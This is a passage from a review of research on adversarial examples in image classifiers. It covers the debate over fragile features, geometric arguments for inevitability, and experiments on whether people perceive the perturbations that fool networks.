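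One worry was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy when labels were assigned at random. Goh found no evidence of this when labels were assigned by a fixed rule, in which case the visible features point to the wrong answer.

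In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some perturbations contain no useful features. He searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way, still give the correct label. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, changing each label to the next one in the list.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the network attacked | 99.6% | 98.6% |
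| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered pictures: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered pictures: labels moved on by one | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned little beyond the visible content and the false rule. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network followed the false rule more often than it gave the correct label. When Nakkiran limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the network gave the correct label slightly more often, 33.2 per cent of the time against 27.3 per cent for the false rule. So fragile features are real, but they do not always outweigh visible ones.

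Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. Each picture is either nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it memorised almost all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, failed on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network. Memorising errors can therefore create adversarial examples even when the pictures are easy to tell apart.

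Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it labelled 63.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and had it label the training set. A new network, trained only on the 18,768 pictures the first had labelled wrongly and on those wrong labels, labelled 49.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

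Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information consists of useful features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse in a field "frog". A second network that learns this association will correctly label many real frogs. They added that Nakkiran's pictures also had labels that matched the first network's output, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, so such labels alone cannot explain the result. This is a strong reply to Wallace, and it also shows how broadly they define a feature, since a green background is scene context.

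Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks rely on shared features. They attacked one network and checked how strongly four others, trained from different random starting weights, reacted to the same altered pictures. If the four hardly reacted, the researchers called the example a bug. By their loosest standard, bugs made up 39.6 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Bugs were also easy to disrupt. The researchers made perturbations designed not to transfer, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures. The network returned to the correct label about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for ordinary PGD perturbations.

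At the perturbation limit most CIFAR-10 benchmarks use, fragile features therefore seem to matter much more than isolated bugs. If fragile features are the main cause, adding context should help little, because a network would still gain accuracy by using them alongside the context. Adversarial training works more directly by penalizing a network for relying on those features. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, it raised the average change per pixel needed to alter a network's features from 0.013 to 0.051.

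### Errors, artefacts or real patterns

Crawford and colleagues assume that whatever several networks react to is a feature of the data. It could instead be a quirk that the networks share because they process pictures in the same way, a possibility that the philosopher Cameron Buckner raised in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

Buckner argues that there is a third possibility besides useful signal and meaningless noise, the *artefact*. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to predict where the light source was, but its shape and colour depend on the lens as much as on the scene. Approximating a signal with a sum of smooth waves also produces an artefact, because the sum overshoots the true value next to a sudden jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but it gives the wrong height for the signal.

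Fragile features might be artefacts of this kind, produced when certain sorts of network process certain sorts of photograph, or they might equally be real patterns that people cannot see. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks plain to people can look vivid to them. Buckner therefore thinks it would be hasty to dismiss fragile features just because people do not notice them.

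The "riddle" in the title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence alone cannot explain why people expect later emeralds to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had equipped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this does not rule out other properties that predict just as well, and a trained network might find some of them.

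Buckner suggests two ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could check whether very different methods find the same feature, or whether changing the feature changes something else in the world. The results of Ilyas and colleagues partly pass the first test, because networks of several designs learned from the altered pictures, though those designs had a good deal in common. Even a clear answer would not settle whether a classifier should use the feature, since that depends on the classifier's purpose. Extra context could expose an artefact only if it was processed in a different way. More photographs of the 3D-printed turtle, for instance, did not help the network that labelled it a rifle.

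### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Geometrical explanations start from the number of values in a picture. If each of n values lies between 0 and 1, the set of all possible pictures is a cube with n dimensions. Shrinking the sides of a three-dimensional cube by 1 per cent leaves 97 per cent of its volume. Doing the same to a cube with 150,528 dimensions leaves practically nothing, so almost all of its volume lies very close to its surface. Similarly, if the region a classifier assigns to a label fills less than half the cube, almost every point in the region is a short distance from the outside.

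In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues turned this into a theorem about every possible classifier, including a perfect one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) restate it in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Of the pictures in a class, the share that the classifier either mislabels or would mislabel after a change of overall length L is at least

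1 − U × exp(−πL²) / (2πL)

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, so it measures how tightly the class is packed. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. With U = 1 and L = 1, the formula gives at least 99.3 per cent. If such a change is spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it alters each value by less than one 8-bit step.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that a smooth generator produces the pictures from lists of random numbers, so that similar lists give similar pictures. The numbers follow a bell curve, and in many dimensions points drawn this way tend to lie near the boundary of any large region. A small change to a list can therefore move its picture into a different class, and smoothness keeps the visible change small.

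Both conclusions depend on their assumptions. Suppose every pixel value in a class of CIFAR-10 pictures stayed within half of its range. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the class would occupy at most 1/2^3,072 of the space of possible pictures, and U would be at least 2^3,072. The first theorem would then give no guarantee until L reached about 26, which means a large change, of nearly half the range, to each value.

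Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They fitted a box around the pictures in each class, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most. For the seeds, the box's typical side was about 0.45 at a resolution of 32 × 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 × 96. The volume of a class therefore shrinks so fast as resolution rises that the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful prediction.

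The exact sizes are uncertain. The method requires more pictures than dimensions, but the seed collection had only 300 per class, so the researchers made 100 altered copies of each picture by flipping, cropping and similar steps. These copies may well vary in fewer ways than new photographs would, which would make the boxes too thin.

An earlier result supports the same conclusion without relying on boxes. Under the theorem, if classes were spread evenly, a classifier could label at most 14.5 per cent of pictures correctly and keep those labels under all changes of length up to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues used randomised smoothing and certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test photographs at that length.

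Tight packing is less of a problem for the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, because a smooth generator can produce pictures that occupy a tiny part of the cube. However, real photographs may not behave like the output of such a generator.

The number of dimensions still seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, looked for the smallest perturbations that fooled them, and compared the most robust network at each resolution. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the average squared change per value needed to fool that network on 90 per cent of pictures fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. The linear account also predicts a fall, but the researchers leave open whether the geometry of the pictures or the design of the networks causes it.

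If the theorems did apply to photographs, context within the picture would not help, because they cover every classifier that takes the picture as its input. A robust classifier is possible if the images within each class are tightly packed and the classes are far enough apart, but nobody has managed to measure that separation for real photographs.

### Errors under random noise

Classifiers make some mistakes when random noise covers a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued that these more ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness.

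The argument is easiest to follow for a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Add noise of strength σ to every value of a correctly labelled picture, and let q be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − q)

This has the same form as the guarantee in randomised smoothing. If the classifier gets 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. For an ImageNet picture, the noise has a typical length of σ × √150,528, or 388σ. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than the typical noisy copy, and an attacker who knows the right direction can reach it with a change too small to see.

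Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but a weaker result holds for error regions of any shape. If a share q of the noisy copies are wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − q) of an error. Adversarial examples near noisy pictures are therefore unavoidable unless the error rate under noise is practically zero.

Lowering that rate moves the nearest error away only slowly. A hundredfold cut, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, moves it from 2.33σ to 3.72σ, which is only 60 per cent further. This may partly explain why Goodfellow and colleagues got so little protection from training on noisy digits. The formula also doesn't explain why noise causes errors, so it links two problems without fully explaining either. On this account, context should help only as far as it lowers the error rate on noisy pictures. It could do so where noise hides an object more than its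 surroundings, but the rate would have to fall enormously to make much difference.

### Label regions that are too large

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the oversized label regions that Nguyen and colleagues had suspected. They argue that the size of these regions explains both adversarial examples and fooling images. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a label as the set of all possible pictures that the network gives that label with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and use gradient ascent until the confidence passes 90 per cent.

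They describe the size of this set by its *participation ratio*, which estimates in how many directions the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples vary independently along each, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three variances of 1 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 1, 0 and 0 give 1, because all the variation lies along one line. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

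| Pictures with one label | Participation ratio | Number of values in each picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Region of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Region of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Region of an ordinary ResNet-50 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Salvatore and colleagues infer that an ordinary network's region for each label fills almost the whole space, so any photograph must be close to the region of every other label. The participation ratio does not fully support this inference. The eight corners of a cube, for example, have a ratio of 3 because they vary equally in three directions, but they have no volume. Regions for different labels also cannot overlap, because two labels cannot both have more than 90 per cent confidence for the same image, so each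 of the ten regions can fill at most a tenth of the space on average.

The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network label it "cat", the samples remain almost pure noise and their participation ratio will be close to the maximum. The figure of 3,060 shows that the "cat" region includes noise of practically every kind, but it is less informative about the parts of the region near photographs. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs, so the large gap does not depend on the participation ratio alone.

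To explain why more dimensions should make a region easier to reach, the researchers used a simplified model. They treated the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is completely flat, nothing reduces that difference. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid reaches out towards the picture by R.

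For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. With d = 10 the first term is about 510, and with d = 3,060 it is only 2. In the researchers' simulation, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to its maximum. Even 50 is far larger than the squared length of a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255, which is at most about 3. The simplified model therefore shows why extra dimensions bring a region closer, but not why it comes as close as it does in real networks.

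Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70 per cent. As they had predicted, the more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random pictures were further from those regions. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. The pattern also appeared in a smaller set of ImageNet networks.

This correlation cannot show which change causes the other. Adversarial training could make networks robust in some other way and shrink their regions as a side effect. The two measurements may also partly capture the same thing. By design, a robust network needs a larger change to an image before it switches labels, so gradient ascent has to move each noise image further, and the result is less like noise. A better test would be to shrink the regions directly, without training on attacks, and check whether robust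 accuracy rises.

Samples from ordinary networks look like noise, as do those from a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in samples from the most robust networks, and only for the labels with the fewest dimensions. The participation ratio for deer was 80, still several times that of photographs.

CLIP, an image-and-language model, offers a test of whether training on captions shrinks these regions. It has no fixed list of labels, so the researchers collected images whose match with a given prompt scored at least 0.6 on CLIP's scale, where 1 is a perfect match. The prompts included "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a string of random letters. All the images looked like noise, and the participation ratio was above 135,000 for every prompt. The regions for real prompts were indistinguishable in size from the region for random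 letters.

The threshold of 0.6 limits what this result shows about ordinary use. A typical photograph scores only about 0.3 against a simple description of its contents, and plain noise scores about 0.25, so the regions leave out nearly all real photographs. The result does show that CLIP, despite learning from captions, can score calculated noise far higher against a text than it scores a real photograph, even when the text is meaningless.

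Context is more likely to help under this account than under the others. A network that required an object's parts to be in the right places before giving a label would accept far fewer pictures. Merely adding context as further evidence would not have this effect, because noise could still score highly on the other evidence.

### More features than dimensions

According to proposals from 2025, the cause lies in how a network stores features. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. This works well if few features are active at once, but each active feature slightly changes the readings of others.

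An attacker can exploit the overlap by changing many features slightly. Suppose 100 minor features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "gibbon" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the picture resembles a gibbon. The small effects add up as in the linear account, but across features instead of pixels. The overlap could also explain transfer, if networks trained in similar ways arrange their features similarly.

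Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the networks were to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, and found that it does. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability therefore comes from networks much simpler than those used in practice. If superposition is the cause, extra context could make a network of the same size easier to fool, because it would have more features to fit into the same space.

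## Do people see in these images what the machine sees?

Most explanations of adversarial examples assume that people do not respond to the patterns that fool a network. Zhou and Firestone pointed out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that few researchers had tested this assumption. Their eight online experiments with 1,800 people tested whether participants could work out which label a machine had given a picture.

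### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone told most of their participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each picture. The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each image appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

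Very crude matching could produce this result. People might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that colour. In the second experiment, people therefore chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and they still tended to pick the first. In two further experiments, people saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another group, who had heard nothing about a machine, answered "What is this?".

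In the remaining experiments, participants matched labels such as "robin" to pictures of coloured static, and guessed which wrong digit a network had read in an altered image of a handwritten digit. They also guessed the machine's label for photographs with a small patch of calculated noise in one corner, and for computer-generated views of objects like the turtle that a network labelled a rifle.

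For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate the share of answers that agreed with the machine.

| Images | Labels or pictures to choose from | Participants who beat guessing | Answers that agreed with the machine | Agreement expected from guessing |
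|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, with a random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
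| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

### How 90 per cent and 10 per cent can describe the same answers

Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for each of 48 images will agree with the machine on about one image. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who agreed on at least two images, plus half of those who agreed on exactly one. A person who matched the machine on five images therefore counted as much as one who matched it on all 48.

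Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would score by this standard. By luck, about 26 per cent would agree with the machine at least twice and 37 per cent exactly once. Adding half of the 37 to the 26 gives a score of about 45 per cent. None of the 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on 24 or more images.

The number of people who did better than guessing is reasonable evidence that the images contain something people can use, but it is a poor measure of how much people and the machine agree. The 10 per cent figure is a better measure of that agreement.

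Agreement also varied widely between images. One that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like one, and many people chose that label. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. When people were guessing the machine's answer, AlexNet's label was their most popular choice for only a quarter of the images. Zhou and Firestone had used a looser standard, and found AlexNet's label among people's five most popular choices for 63 per cent of the images.

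The fall in agreement from 74 per cent with two labels to 10 per cent with 48 is what one would expect if people were ruling out unlikely labels. Suppose that people see nothing useful in half of the images and guess. For the other half, they can narrow the 48 labels to a shortlist of five that includes the machine's, and pick one at random. With 48 labels, they will agree with the machine on 2 per cent of the first half and 20 per cent of the second, or 11 per cent overall. With two labels, the wrong label, chosen at random, is seldom on the shortlist, so they will agree on 50 per cent of the first half and about 96 per cent of the second, or 73 per cent overall.

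To test this kind of explanation, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the images and offered four labels for each. AlexNet had given the label "volcano" to an image containing a fluorescent orange curve. The researchers chose "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the wrong answers, which can also have a glowing curve. With wrong answers like these, people agreed with the machine 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Another group, given random wrong answers, agreed 49.8 per cent of the time.

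The researchers picked the similar labels by eye to make the choice hard, so 28.5 per cent is not a typical level of agreement. AlexNet's 1,000 labels included all of these, and it still gave its own answer with over 99 per cent confidence. A few features were enough to produce that confidence, but people could tell from them only what sort of thing the picture might show.

### Images that people cannot decipher

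Whether people can decipher a fooling image depends heavily on the image. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group to pick the images that looked most and least like the labelled object, then asked new participants to choose between the original label and random wrong ones for each image. They chose the original label well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although AlexNet was equally confident about both.

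People rarely agreed with the labels that a network for handwritten digits gave to patterned images and static. Their agreement was close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 26 per cent for images that had fooled a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers then made static by gradient ascent, and people did no better than guessing at matching any of these pictures to its label. Zhou and Firestone's participants had done better with static from an evolutionary search, perhaps because many of those pictures have a faint object-like patch near the centre.

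A fooling image may depend on the quirks of one network, and people's failure to decipher it would then be weak evidence about networks in general. Dujmović and colleagues therefore found 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. People did no better with these images. When the wrong labels shared visible features with the image, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than guessing would predict. They agreed with one another more often than with the networks, so they did see something in the images, though not what the networks' labels described. The comparison favours the networks a little because the researchers selected the images for agreement among networks, not people.

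Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image that a network labels a gibbon, even with only those two labels to choose from. They thought this might be because the eye cannot register such small changes, rather than because of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also misclassify objects that have been recoloured or turned to an odd angle, and people can easily see those changes.

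### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations could affect people who saw the images only briefly. They calculated each perturbation against ten networks at once to make it more likely to transfer to people. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre, because human eyesight is sharp only near the centre of gaze.

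Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black and white patterns that cut short their visual processing of it. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the usual limit in tests on ImageNet. It was visible, but people with time to look could generally still tell what the picture showed.

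People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but this could be because any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same strength, colours and texture, but its details no longer line up with those of the picture. If noise alone caused the extra mistakes, both versions should cause equally many.

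When Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reported this experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), they estimated that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. The effect on networks was far larger. The attack succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time against two networks that had not been used to calculate the perturbation, while the flipped version changed their answers for fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures.

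Flipping the perturbation is an imperfect control, because a perturbation that lines up with the picture may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, and flipping it would uncover them. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit, people still made more errors with the aligned perturbation (13.5 per cent) than with the flipped one (8.9 per cent), so part of the original effect may come from hiding useful details.

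Another of the original tests avoids this problem. Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choice was between cat and dog. Hiding parts of an aeroplane should not make anyone prefer one animal to the other. People still chose the target label more than half of the time for all three pairs of labels.

The researchers suggested two reasons why people with more time are not fooled. The brain has many connections that carry signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, and given time, these may correct the first impression. Or people with unlimited time may have weaknesses that can't be found using these networks, which pass information only forwards.

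### Unlimited time and very small changes

Veerabadran and colleagues next removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 steps. Few people will call an altered picture of an omelette a cat if they have time to study it, so the researchers showed two nearly identical versions side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same thing, so people could not choose between them just by recognizing what it was.

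They ran three experiments, each with nearly 400 people. The experiments differed in what was shown next to the picture altered towards the label in question. The middle column of the table shows how far people's choices moved from an even split towards the version the networks favoured.

| The other version of the picture | Shift towards the networks' choice | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
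| Altered to look less like the label | 3–5 points | One version may be sharper than the other |
| The same perturbation, flipped left to right | 5–7 points | One version may look more distorted |
| Altered towards a different label | 5–7 points | People may read an odd question in different ways |

Flipping the noise left to right is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the two sides of a photograph usually resemble each other more than its top and bottom do. The version with unflipped noise looked more distorted, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. In the third comparison, people saw one version of an omelette altered towards "cat" and another altered towards "truck". They tended to choose one when asked about cats and the other when asked about trucks. General distortion cannot explain this difference, because the pictures were the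 same for both questions.

Even changes of 2 steps had a measurable effect on people. In the third experiment, they chose as the networks did 52 per cent of the time with these changes, about two more choices in every hundred than chance. A network that had played no part in making the pictures did so 85.3 per cent of the time. People were sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but the patterns influenced them very little. When asked only to label an altered picture, people made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps.

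Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks share this sensitivity because both have picked up subtle regularities in natural images, not because their wiring is similar. Perturbations made with convolutional networks influenced people, but so did those made with vision transformers, which are less like the brain. In a direct comparison, people more often chose the picture altered with transformers, whose perturbations tend to follow the edges of objects.

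They offer several reasons why networks still react much more strongly than people do. People learn to see in a much richer environment and use vision for many purposes besides naming things, whereas the networks learned only to label photographs. Networks also represent three-dimensional structure indirectly at best, and most lack the brain's feedback connections. The first and third reasons are partly about wider knowledge, but the experiments did not test whether supplying that knowledge would make a network less sensitive.

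### Stronger effects from robust networks

These perturbations came mainly from ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks and found much larger effects on people. They used PGD to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal and showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose one of the nine names.

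Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall length of the change, the same measure Szegedy's team had used. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a length of about 130. Random noise of length 30 does not stop people from recognising an object, so the researchers mostly kept their changes to that length or less.

At a length of 30, perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people, but with those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90 per cent of people's answers did not match the original animal. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent from guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same length, had no such effect. Giving people more time to view the images, up to 800 milliseconds, also made little difference.

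The effect also appeared when the researchers started from images other than animals. People named the target in 55 per cent of cases when the starting images were assorted internet photographs and in 70 per cent when they were random noise, although some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing.

These changes are small compared with the difference between two photographs, but they are not tiny. A change of length 30, spread evenly, moves each of the image's 150,528 values by about 20 of the 255 steps. The usual ImageNet limit of 4 steps allows a length of at most about 6. It is also debatable whether the participants were fooled, because if a perturbation adds enough of a bird to a picture of a dog, "bird" may be a fair answer. Bartoldson and colleagues had found the same problem with some attacks on their robust network.

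The experiment still shows that adversarial training brings the patterns a network responds to closer to those that matter to people. The match is incomplete, since the perturbation had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's answers as often as it disrupted those of a second robust network.

### Images that match only inside a network

Another way to compare people with networks is to ask what each of them ignores. A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks the same as pure yellow light, although the two are physically different. Scientists call such a pair *metamers*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks:

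1. Show the network a photograph and record all its internal results at one chosen layer.
2. Start a second picture from random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels by gradient steps until the internal results at that layer nearly match those for the photograph.

Later layers receive only the chosen layer's output, so from there on the network processes the two pictures in almost the same way and gives them the same label. If the network had discarded only details that people also ignore, people should recognise the second picture as the same kind of object.

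People could usually recognise pictures matched at an early layer. Recognition fell for pictures matched at later layers, and at the last ones people did little better than guessing among 16 categories. Many of the pictures looked like noise. The same thing happened with all ten standard image networks tested, with networks trained without labels, and with networks that recognise spoken words.

Comparing people and machines on these pictures is a stricter test than comparing them on fooling images. A fooling image has to match a real object only in the network's final score, and a search might find an unusual way to produce that score. These pictures match a particular photograph in thousands of the network's internal results, yet people see nothing in them.

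Changes to training or design made the pictures easier to recognise, but never as easy as ordinary photographs. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and the pictures hardest for those networks also tended to be hardest for people. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, rather than shared by all networks and lacking in people.

### Are there adversarial examples for people?

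Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that nobody has yet found a true adversarial example for people. With a network, an attacker can choose almost any picture and almost any wrong label, then find a tiny change to the picture that makes the network give that label. In their example, changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1 per cent of its range made a ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile.

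They believe that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile, and call this the "crocodile conjecture". They say it would be refuted if people who looked straight at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds chose "crocodile" when asked to pick between "banana" and "crocodile".

The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues does not meet this standard. Its perturbations were more than twelve times as large, and it used only pairs of similar things, such as cats and dogs. People saw the pictures so briefly that they labelled only about 75 per cent of the unaltered ones correctly. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these sensible choices for detecting a small effect, but think other researchers have read too much into the result.

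The later experiments do not refute the conjecture either. The smallest changes that Veerabadran and colleagues used are within the limit, but they only influenced people's choice between two versions of the same picture. The perturbations from robust networks did change what people said they saw, but they were nearly eight times the limit.

The conjecture is hard to test fairly, as Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge. An attacker can calculate how every pixel affects a network's scores, but nobody can do this for a brain. People's answers also vary from one trial to the next and depend on what they have just seen. In all of the experiments so far, researchers had to use perturbations designed to fool networks and hope that they would also fool people. Such perturbations don't reliably fool even other networks, so the lack of known examples is weaker evidence than it would be if someone could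 attack a person's vision directly. Wichmann and Geirhos have a separate reason for their belief, which is that people rely mainly on shape, and tiny changes to pixels don't change an object's outline.

### Optical illusions and machine errors

People make striking visual errors too, which is why OpenAI and others compare adversarial examples to optical illusions. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, thinks the comparison plays down the machines' problem.

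Human illusions and adversarial images have different causes. Human vision measures contrasts and relative differences, much as a person dipping a finger in water can tell warmer from cooler but not the exact temperature. Borji argues that this makes human vision dependable under changing conditions but also causes a few illusions. Different illusions exploit different abilities, such as judging motion or grouping shapes, while an adversarial perturbation exploits whatever raises the classifier's score for a label.

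Illusions are also much less general than images that fool classifiers. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that each illusion depends on a particular arrangement, such as the line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. No known illusion provides a method for making any picture look like any other object.

Borji adds that illusions take skill to make. In a well-known drawing that shows either a young woman or an old one, the artist had to place each line so that it fit both faces. Fooling a network may take one step along the gradient. Part of this difference arises because illusion makers have no gradient to follow. Gaziv and colleagues could alter a batch of 100 pictures in about five minutes, and many of those pictures changed what people reported seeing. Making such pictures no longer requires an artist, but fooling people still takes larger changes than fooling a network.

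Both kinds of error can persist. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer, and an unchanged classifier will give the same wrong label each time it receives the same altered picture. But many perturbations stop working after a slight rotation or change of size, while plenty of illusions survive both. The person looking at the lines also knows that they are equal. A simple classifier produces only a label, so it cannot also record that the label is wrong.

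Zhou and Firestone suggest a different comparison, with a cloud that looks like a dog. People can see the likeness without thinking that the cloud is a dog, but a classifier has to give its best-fitting label whether something is a dog or only looks like one. A patterned image may look more like a bagel than like most other things on the classifier's list, which makes "bagel" a reasonable choice from that list. This explanation fits the patterned images well, but it does not account for the very high confidence, and it hardly applies to the altered panda, which looks nothing like a gibbon.

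### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

If adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision, the most robust classifiers might sort pictures much as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this by looking for images that such classifiers disagree on. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture.

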